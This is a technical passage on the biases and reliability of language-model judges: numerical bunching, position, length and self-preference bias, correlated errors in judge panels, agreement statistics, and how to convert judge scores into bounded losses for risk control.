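Many judges avoid both ends of the scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models graded essays from Brazil's ENEM exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, they gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. If these scores were converted to losses from 0 to 1, the models' losses would be about 0.06 lower than people's for the weakest essays and 0.22 higher for the strongest. Part of this gap may come from the human grades, since the essays people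 graded highest will include some they overrated. But judges also give high grades less often overall. In an essay-grading test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 25.4% of individual human ratings were a 4 or a 5, while none of the five Jev judges gave these grades more than 9.3% of the time on any trait. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines the same tendency to score towards the middle in clinical scoring, where it could affect patients' safety.

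Some bunching comes from a bias toward particular numbers. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. On a scale from 0 to 9, the aligned models often gave translations grades close to 8, even for language pairs whose human grades were distributed quite differently. The more sharply a model's grades peaked, the less they tended to correlate with human grades. Most models still graded better after alignment than before, presumably because they followed the instructions better. Changing the range of the scale reduced the bias more than changing the temperature or recalibrating the distribution did, but the paper gives no rule for choosing the new range.

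Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, correct for favorite numbers directly. They ask the judge for random numbers on the grading scale and record the probability it gives to each, P_random(y). A model with no favorites would give every number the same probability, U. They then adjust the judge's probabilities when it grades a real answer:

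new p(y) ∝ p(y) × (U / P_random(y))^c

The constant c sets the strength of the correction and is tuned on human-graded examples. On a scale from 0 to 9, the uniform probability U is 0.1. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.4 when asked for a random number, a correction with c = 1 divides the weight of 8 by 0.4/0.1 = 4. This method also needs token probabilities.

The version of the correction that includes the grading task in the request for random numbers raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.62 to 0.72 across five small open models. Most of the gain came from one Llama model, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the correction made little difference. Most of the judges gave 3 out of 4 far too often, but they did not especially favor 3 when asked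 for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Bunching can evidently come from how a judge approaches a task as well as from its preference for certain numbers.

### Noise, systematic error and a budget of calls

A judge's repeated grades for one answer vary around an average because of noise, and the gap between that average and the human grade is systematic error. If the average is 1 point too high and the grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical error of a single grade is √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8. Averaging nine grades reduces it to √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, but averaging more grades cannot reduce it below 1.

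Systematic error can be large. On the ENEM essays, the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* ranged from Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 30 points above the human grades, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 189 points below them. On another collection of essays, pairs of trained human graders differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the spread among the judges was 15% to 33%. Rank correlations don't reflect such differences, because adding a constant to every grade leaves their order unchanged.

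Averaging the scores of several different judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of their six judges. If the errors are equally large, averaging six such judges reduces the variance of the error by only 19%, compared with 83% if the errors were independent.

Where noise is the main problem, some answers need more calls than others. A judge may grade a sum almost identically every time but vary widely on advice about leadership. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a fixed number of calls, B, among K answers so as to keep the largest error in any answer's average grade small. If σᵢ² is the variance of the grades for answer i and nᵢ is the number of calls it has had so far, the next call goes to the answer with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ. Each answer ends up with a share of the calls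 proportional to its variance. With variances of 4 and 1 and a budget of 50 calls, the first answer gets 40 and the second gets 10. Under standard assumptions about the noise, and ignoring rounding, the largest error is at most

√( 2 Σσᵢ² ln(2K/δ) / B )

with probability at least 1 − δ. In practice the variances are unknown, so the method starts by calling the judge equally often for every answer, then uses cautious estimates of the variances that it updates as grades come in.

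Saha and colleagues simulated this on 1,000 answers by drawing from 30 stored grades for each. When GPT-4.1 nano graded helpfulness, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 when the calls were divided equally among the answers. With 100,000 calls, equal division gave 0.29. They conclude that their method roughly halves the cost, but it matched or beat an equal division of twice as many calls in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality they tested. The initial phase alone took about 20 calls per answer, so the simulations don't show any benefit for a developer who can afford only five.

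The method treats the judge's long-run average as the true score, so it does not correct systematic error. It also aims to grade every answer accurately, which is more than an estimate of risk requires. Suppose a developer has plenty of answers but only N calls to the judge, and makes m calls for each answer graded. If τ² is the variance between answers' true average losses and σ² is the variance of the noise in a single loss, the variance of the estimated mean loss is (mτ² + σ²)/N. This is smallest when m = 1, so grading more answers once is better than grading fewer answers repeatedly.

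### Predicting human scores from the judge's output

Reducing systematic error takes some human grades. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, leave the judge as it is and fit a regression to its output. The judge writes an explanation and a score, b. A program converts the explanation into a list of numbers, φ, that represents its content, and the regression predicts the human score as

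θ · φ + w · b + c,

where human-graded examples determine the weights θ and w and the constant c. If θ and c are 0 and w is 1, the prediction is just the judge's own score, so with enough data the regression should do at least as well as the judge. This version doesn't need token probabilities, although another version that predicts the probability of each score does.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the regression on summaries that people had graded from 1 to 7. Fitting it to 859 human scores reduced the mean squared error of a judge called Prometheus from 6.35 to 2.63, and even 86 scores were enough to improve on the original judge. But the rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.32 to 0.29. It also fell for a Llama judge on these summaries but rose for both judges on a set of chatbot answers.

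A rough calculation suggests why the error could fall so far without any improvement in the ranking. The regression's predictions had an ordinary correlation of 0.32 with the human scores, and a well-fitted prediction with that correlation explains about 0.32², or 10%, of the variance in those scores. Giving every summary the average human score would therefore have produced a squared error of about 2.9. Most of the improvement must have come from correcting the judge's overall level and spread, not from distinguishing good summaries from bad ones more accurately. This kind of correction helps in estimating average loss, but it would do little to help a gate pick out the bad summaries.

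The regression can also predict scores outside the scale, such as 7.4 out of 7, so a program has to clip them before converting them into bounded losses. The human-graded examples used to fit the regression shouldn't also be used to choose the threshold, because the corrected judge will look more accurate on them than on new answers.

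## Agreement, consistency and bias of judges

Developers usually check whether a judge's grades can replace human ones by having people grade some of the same answers and measuring how often the verdicts match. This measure, called raw agreement, can be high even when the judge marks half of the wrong answers as correct.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as correct or wrong.

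| | Person: correct | Person: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge: wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, so raw agreement is 0.85. But both mark most answers as correct, and they would often agree even if the judge gave out its 85 "correct" marks at random. By chance, both would say "correct" for 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of answers and "wrong" for 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, which makes 71%. Cohen's κ subtracts this chance agreement, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and divides by the most that any judge could have gained over chance:

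κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

Neither number shows which way the judge errs. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the average human loss in this example is 0.20 and the average judged loss is 0.15. If the judge had rejected 10 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones, with the same 75 correct answers accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected, κ would still be 0.48, but the judged loss would be 0.05 too high instead of 0.05 too low. The judge's two error rates are more useful for risk control. This judge rejects 5 of 80 correct answers (6%) and accepts 10 of 20 wrong ones (50%).

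*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge with fixed error rates can overestimate one system's accuracy and underestimate another's. This judge would rate a system that is right 80% of the time as 85% accurate, but one that is right 95% of the time as only 92% accurate, because the better system produces fewer wrong answers that the judge can mistakenly accept and more correct ones that it can mistakenly reject.

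Two other measures need no human grades. Test-retest reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when it grades the same items again. The position-flip rate, used in pairwise grading, is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. A judge can do perfectly on both measures and still be wrong, for example by always picking the worse answer.

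### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues measured raw agreement and κ for 21 judges from nine providers, and test-retest reliability and flip rates for 17 of them. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026, at a temperature of 0 and with built-in reasoning off or minimal. Their three benchmarks are all pairwise. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which experts preferred one answer or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

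| Benchmark | Raw agreement | κ | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | 24 |
| RewardBench | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | 10 |

On MT-Bench, κ was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge, including the newest. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which κ corrects for. They warn that a judge advertised as agreeing with people 85% of the time has a κ of only about 0.48.

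Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between 85% agreement and a κ of 0.48 on MT-Bench. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 2p_o − 1, so 85% agreement should give a κ of 0.70. This formula works on RewardBench, where GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of the labels, which gives a κ of 0.880 against a reported 0.879. It fails on MT-Bench, almost certainly because of ties. Norman and colleagues exclude pairs that people called a tie when they compute raw agreement, but their κ apparently includes them. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and a κ of 0.48 corresponds to observed agreement of about 65%. The original MT-Bench figures fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. So of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48, about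 20 come from including ties and about 17 from correcting for chance.

Judges do badly on tied pairs because they seldom call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie for only 4.25% of single-turn questions, even though ties also included pairs in which both answers were poor.

People also disagree about which answers are equally good. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two people gave the same verdict 63% to 67% of the time when ties counted, or a κ of about 0.45 to 0.50 by the same arithmetic. Most of the 21 judges are in or near that range. Their low κ on MT-Bench is therefore due as much to the questions as to the judges, and a perfect judge could hardly score much higher against a single person's votes.

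This ceiling makes MT-Bench a poor test for choosing between judges. Its highest and lowest κ are 13.5 points apart, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, so small differences in κ move a judge many places in the rankings. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, first and fourth. A judge's MT-Bench score is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges factual correctness.

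### Repeatable verdicts that depend on order

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 (1 is perfect), but it also had the largest position bias. Norman and colleagues measure position bias by showing every pair of answers in both orders and taking the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. For Qwen 3 8B this was 0.192, so answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable but biased, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Running either judge again would have reproduced the bias. The related Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias (0.002), so a model's family is a poor guide to its position bias.

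Position bias can be small on average even when order affects many verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Some of those changes were probably noise, since its test-retest reliability was among the lowest, at 0.888. Comparing the 18% with how often its verdicts change when the order stays the same would separate noise from the effect of order.

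The order of the answers matters more when they are hard to tell apart. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, although the two strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw their rates fall to about 2%.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for another kind of inconsistency, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no ranking fits its verdicts. They had 13 models compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. When all six answers came from the same model, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. People were also an unreliable standard, giving inconsistent verdicts for about a third of pairs on complex tasks.

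### Replacing the judge

Developers often switch judges when a better or cheaper model appears. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested the effect of such switches in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of human-labeled examples.

On pairwise data, only two of 18 comparisons between one model and the next showed a clear gain, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. On LLMBar, a benchmark that includes wrong answers written to look appealing, accuracy rose from 0.463 with the 1.7B model to 0.617 with the 4B model. No judge was best on every dataset. The only dataset with pointwise grades had 200 answers to technical questions, labeled on a three-level scale. On that dataset, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human labels 53% of the time and the smallest 60%,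 but this difference could easily be chance in so small a sample.

More accurate judges were generally less sensitive to order. On LLMBar, the flip rate was 32% for Qwen3 1.7B and between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax models. Flip rate and accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 across the eight judges. But MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

Two judges with equal accuracy can make different mistakes and therefore assign different losses to the same answers. A developer who calibrates a threshold with one judge and then switches to another needs to calibrate again, even if the new judge is better.

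### Two measures of length bias

Yang and colleagues also added a fixed, generic and harmless piece of text to answers on LLMBar and found that this padding affected the verdicts. Their measure of this bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges and recommend that developers stop treating it as a main concern in standard pairwise grading. MiniMax M2.7 was in both studies, so a difference between old and new models can't explain the disagreement.

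Norman and colleagues took existing pairs of answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge and 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7. But long and short answers differ in other ways too. If the longer answers in a sample tend to ramble, a judge might mark them down for rambling and up for length, and the two effects could cancel. If the longer answers tend to be better, even an unbiased judge should prefer them, so a correlation of zero would suggest a bias against length. Padding an answer changes its length and leaves the rest alone, so it tests more directly than this correlation whether extra words affect a verdict.

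Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude each preferred the repetitive answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

The padding results are limited because Yang and colleagues used one string on one deliberately difficult benchmark, and few real answers contain pure padding. For a particular system, a developer can pad answers that people have graded and measure how much the judge's scores change. This test works equally well for pointwise grading. It matters most when the system can influence the length of its answers, because tuning the system to reduce the judged loss might only make it wordier.

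### Juries that make the same mistakes

A jury combines several verdicts, usually by majority vote. If each vote is right 70% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that real juries gain much less than this and explain why with a simple model.

In this model, each question has its own probability, q, that a vote on it will be right. It might be 0.99 for an easy question and 0.02 for a trap. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution whose mean is the judge's overall accuracy, p. The parameters of the distribution are pt and (1 − p)t, where t = 1/ρ − 1 and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same question. If ρ is near 0, almost every question has a q close to p. If ρ is near 1, nearly every question has a q close to 0 or 1, and asking again produces the same verdict. The number of right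 votes out of K then has a beta-binomial distribution:

P(k right) = C(K, k) · B(k + pt, K − k + (1 − p)t) / B(pt, (1 − p)t),

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of K and B is the beta function.

For p = 0.7, ρ = 0.7 and five votes, t is 0.43. The probabilities of five, four and three right votes are 0.564, 0.084 and 0.058, so the majority is right 70.6% of the time. This is only 0.6 percentage points better than a single vote, for four extra calls to the judge. The five votes are unanimous 74% of the time, but nearly a quarter of those verdicts are wrong, so unanimity isn't strong evidence that a verdict is right.

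The example is realistic. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models and above 0.94 for Qwen3. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy from 0.463 to 0.482. The statistical model with correlated errors predicted the juries' accuracy on LLMBar with a median error of 0.008, compared with 0.078 for the model with independent votes.

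Different models share many mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A common formula converts the average error correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges, n_eff, is 2.2. It can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges with this correlation are added. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

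Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on three datasets, scoring 84.2% on one of them, where the panel scored 77.7%. But identifying the best judge requires human labels. On the main dataset, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel reached 72.0%, so a panel still benefits a developer who would otherwise pick a judge without labels. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every member, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

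Using the best models from several companies does not make the models' errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | n_eff | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.705 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
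| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 0.900 |
| All eleven models | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

The three strongest judges shared the most errors even though they came from different companies, presumably because they erred only on the hardest pairs. Adding weaker judges doubled n_eff but didn't produce the most accurate majority. The mixed panel's majority was the most accurate on 300 comparisons of safety, where the strong judges had less of an advantage, scoring 0.713 against 0.680 for GPT, Claude and Grok.

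Shared errors also distort statistical tests. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes as independent observations, up to 28% of their comparisons between two sets of answers became significant only because of that assumption. In risk control, the same mistake would make the margin for sampling error too small. If ten judges grade 100 calibration answers, the calibration set still contains 100 losses, not 1,000.

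Debate between judges changed verdicts much more than voting did. When Qwen3 1.7B debated GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, for up to three rounds, the accuracy of their final verdicts was 0.317 higher than in the first round. But Yang and colleagues' program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so part of the gain may have come from later replies being readable.

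### Biases in grading one answer

Most of this evidence comes from pairwise grading, while a bounded loss usually comes from grading one answer at a time, often against a reference. With only one answer, the judge can't be biased by the order of the answers or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. However, other parts of the prompt can still bias the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in rubric-based judging, and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) lists biases from the order of the rubric, the labels of the scores, and any score attached to the reference answer. These biases are in addition to the effects of the scale itself.

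**Self-preference** carries over to pointwise grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models check their own and one another's answers against yes-or-no criteria. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

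For simple instructions such as "no commas", which a program can check, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5 and only two were clearly above 1. On programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass a given test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so the ratio compares two fairly small error rates, but a developer who looked only at its accuracy would miss the bias. The ratio might be high because a strong model's mistakes are subtle and would fool any judge. It fell when Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, but was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Giving the judges more time to reason about simple instructions didn't reduce self-preference.

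On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel did, after allowing for its general severity. A small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 more, while the Llama models showed no self-preference. The bias was weaker than in pairwise grading and about as strong as when the judge gave a single overall score. The contrast between simple instructions and code suggests that a clear reference will limit self-preference more when the judge can easily compare it with the answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's biases verdicts in both directions. The simplest precautions are to remove such labels and to use a judge from a different family than the system it grades.

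**Leniency** is the bias that matters most for a guarantee, because it hides losses, while strictness only makes the system withhold good answers. In *OSReward* (2026), judges looked at records of AI agents using a computer and decided whether each task had succeeded. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task.

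Newer judges aren't all lenient. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, all of which classified between 92.7% and 98.3% of answers correctly. On the items closest to agreement, some judges made only wrong acceptances and others only wrong rejections. Gemini 3.7 Flash was at the lenient extreme, and GPT-5.5 was among the strictest. Replacing a lenient judge with a strict one could change the judged loss noticeably while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

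**Style and signs of authority** can sway a judge, whatever text it is grading. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that made-up citations and rich formatting influence both language-model judges and people. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept pairs of summaries fixed and changed only their labels, which were true, false, or official-looking badges that carried no information. The labels shifted the judges' choices and explanations, and sometimes shifted the explanation even when the choice stayed the same. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge relied on the text. These comparisons were pairwise, but an answer graded alone can also contain a fake citation. Such cues probably have less influence when the judge can compare the answer with a short factual reference. Tests on ordinary answers don't show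 how well a judge would resist answers deliberately written to exploit its weaknesses.

A judge may even fail to detect that the material it needs is missing. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models that can read images score answers about pictures from 1 to 10, then score them again with the question deleted and the picture replaced by a black rectangle. The second score should be very low, because the judge has nothing to check the answer against. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the greatest possible drop, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 20% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 14%. Judges often failed this test even though nearly all of them marked an answer down sharply when the question was about something else. A program that accidentally leaves the reference out of the prompt might likewise go on producing plausible grades.

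### Measured effects of the remedies

| Remedy | Measured effect | Kind of grading |
|---|---|---|
| Three example verdicts in the prompt | GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 77.5% of pairs, up from 65.0% (Zheng and colleagues) | Pairwise |
| Judge solves the problem before grading | GPT-4 accepted a wrong mathematics answer in 6 of 20 cases, down from 14 (Zheng and colleagues) | Pairwise |
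| Judge's own separate solution as the reference | The same figure fell to 3 of 20 (Zheng and colleagues) | Pairwise |
| Judge writes its own rubric first | Inconsistency between orders fell by 16.1%, and contradictions within rankings by 11.0% (Feng and colleagues) | Pairwise |
| Longer, more detailed prompt | The leniency rate fell from 81.3% to 52.4% (*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*) | Pointwise |
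| Majority vote of five model families | The self-preference ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2 (Pombal and colleagues) | Pointwise |

The standard remedy for order bias in pairwise grading is to call the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of correction raised consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. In Zheng and colleagues' version, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times; otherwise the result is a tie. This prevents the order from determining the winner, but it doesn't show which answer is better, and it doubles the number of judge calls. Randomizing the order requires no extra calls and cancels the bias when averaged over many comparisons, although individual verdicts still depend on the order.

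Giving the judge a reference answer is the most useful way to improve its grading of correctness, and Krumdick and colleagues' tests showed that this works for pointwise grading too. In Zheng and colleagues' test, references reduced wrong acceptances from 14 to 3, but the test covered only 20 verdicts. The judge also wrote the references itself, so the improvement would not carry over to problems that it can't solve.

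On the programming problems, a mixed panel reduced self-preference for four of its five members. On the simple instructions, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance, and the five judges tended to pass the same criteria that the answers had failed. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. A panel of five costs about five times as much as one judge of average price, so for many systems the money may be better spent on one stronger judge from a different family or on human grades.

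Tapwal and colleagues recommend making the judge commit to its evidence before scoring. The judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes passages from the source. It then scores from those notes alone and can't change them. Verdicts were considerably less sensitive to labels with this procedure than with ordinary prompting or step-by-step reasoning. The same procedure could work for a single answer, with quotations taken from the reference.

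None of these remedies removes a mistake that every available judge makes. To detect one, people must grade the system's own answers, ideally including enough wrong answers to estimate how often the judge accepts them. If people check 100 random answers and only 5 are wrong, a judge that accepts 2 of those 5 could have a true rate of accepting wrong answers anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Checking more answers that are likely to be wrong narrows this range with much less grading than checking more random ones.

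## Turning a judge's score into a loss between 0 and 1

A loss must be higher for worse answers, but judges usually give better answers higher scores, so the score has to be reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. What a target risk of 0.10 permits depends heavily on the formula used for this conversion.

### The linear conversion

Suppose a scale runs from a, the worst score, to b, the best. The top score should give a loss of 0 and the bottom score a loss of 1. An answer with score s falls short of the top by b − s, and the largest possible shortfall is b − a, so the straight-line conversion is

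ℓ = (b − s)/(b − a).

The conversion for the seasons reply, 1 − s/10, and the severity that Pang and colleagues use, 1 − J/100, are special cases with a = 0.

Dividing by the top score works there only because both scales start at 0. On a scale that starts at 1, as many do, it gives the lowest score a value above 0.

| Score from 1 to 5 | Correct loss, (5 − s)/4 | Mistaken loss, 1 − s/5 |
|---|---|---|
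| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The mistaken loss is always four-fifths of the correct one, so it can never reach 1. Because it still lies between 0 and 1, risk control raises no error, but a system that just meets a target of 0.10 under the mistaken loss has a risk of 0.125 under the correct one. The documentation for a small evaluation tool, context-bench's *llm judge*, rescales ratings with (rating − 1)/4, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the correct loss.

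Some scores are already higher for worse answers, as a loss should be, and don't need to be reversed. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a high score is good on six of the seven metrics, but on the seventh a 1 means that the answer contains a hallucination. Reversing all seven scores would give every hallucination a loss of 0.

The limits a and b have to be the ends of the scale in the prompt, even if the data never reach them. Suppose 500 calibration answers score between 4 and 9 out of 10, and a developer sets a = 4 and b = 9. A later answer that scores 2 then has a loss of 1.4, which is above the limit of 1. Clipping the loss at 1 hides this, but one unusual calibration answer can still change the loss of every other answer. If the calibration set had included a 0, the loss for a score of 7 would have been 0.22 instead of 0.40. The calibration answers would also have helped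 to define the loss while the next answer had no part in it, so the calibration losses and the next answer's loss would no longer be exchangeable. NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a software guide, avoids these problems by having the developer declare a scale's minimum and maximum before grading starts.

Some judges bunch their scores near the top of the scale. Two in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* gave even rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8. A developer can safely spread these scores over more of the range from 0 to 1 by picking new limits from separate data, fixing them before calibration, and giving any score beyond them a loss of 0 or 1. But this won't help the judge tell good answers from bad ones, and it gives a middling score the same loss as the worst score.

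Judges also return scores between the permitted ones. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, the judge Qwen3.8-27B did so for 8% of its scores on a five-level scale. The researchers rounded these to the nearest level, with ties going up, which raised one of the judge's averages by 0.015. The linear formula accepts any number between a and b, so it needs no rounding. If a loss requires fixed levels, rounding toward the worse level is safer when the loss is used in a guarantee.

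### Five scores and three losses

Suppose five answers score 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0 out of 10. A developer could use the linear loss, square it, or set a pass mark of 8 and give every lower score a loss of 1.

| Score | Linear | Pass mark of 8 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.292 |

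Each column uses the same answers and the same judge, but the average loss under the pass mark is twice the average squared loss. A target of 0.10 must therefore mean something different for each loss. Three imaginary systems illustrate the size of the difference.

| System | Linear risk | Pass-mark risk | Squared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer scores 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Every answer scores 7 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.09 |
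| Nine in ten answers score 10, one in ten scores 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the system releases every answer, a target of 0.10 with the linear loss requires an average score of at least 9. With the pass mark, the same target allows one answer in ten to score below 8, by any amount. A system that scores 7 every time meets the target with the squared loss but misses it by a wide margin with the other two.

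A guarantee on one loss gives only a loose guarantee on another. If scores are whole numbers, every answer that misses the pass mark has a linear loss of at least 0.3, so up to a third of the answers can miss it when the linear risk is 0.10. When the squared risk is 0.10, the linear risk can be as high as √0.10, or about 0.32.

The linear loss suits a developer who cares about average quality and thinks each point matters equally. A pass mark suits work that is either usable or not, such as a translation that someone has to redo if it falls below a standard. Squaring the loss suits cases where one disastrous answer is worse than several slightly flawed ones. A developer who considers even small flaws serious can take the square root instead, which raises the average loss for the five scores to 0.53. The developer has to choose the loss before calibration, because trying several and keeping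 the one that meets the target would undermine the guarantee.

Noise in the judge's scores affects the three losses differently. If a judge gives the same answer 7 and 8 on different days, the linear loss moves by 0.1, while the loss under a pass mark of 8 jumps from 1 to 0. These jumps matter more for judges that often give the same score. If many answers score exactly 8, a judge that becomes slightly stricter can turn them all into failures. Squaring adds a bias, because noise raises the expected squared loss by its variance. If two calls to a judge return 10 and 4, the squared loss of their average score is 0.09, but the average of their squared losses is 0.18. The linear loss is the same whether the program averages the scores before or after converting them to losses.

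### Are the steps equal?

A linear loss treats a drop from 5 to 4 as equal to a drop from 2 to 1, but nothing in the scale supports this. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) points out that survey ratings in studies of how people use computers have an order but no distances between the levels. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) criticize leaderboards that average judges' scores for the same reason. They warn that averaging can reverse the apparent order of two systems, and that more data won't fix this.

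Their alternative is the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing. It makes the probability that a judge gives score k, counting from 0, proportional to

exp( Σₘ₌₁ᵏ (q − d − v − tₘ) ),

where q is the ability of the system, d the difficulty of the question and v the severity of the judge. Each tₘ is a hurdle, the level at which the judge is equally likely to give m − 1 and m. The model estimates the hurdles from the data and lets them be unevenly spaced, so it can show that a judge gives a 4 easily but hardly ever a 5.

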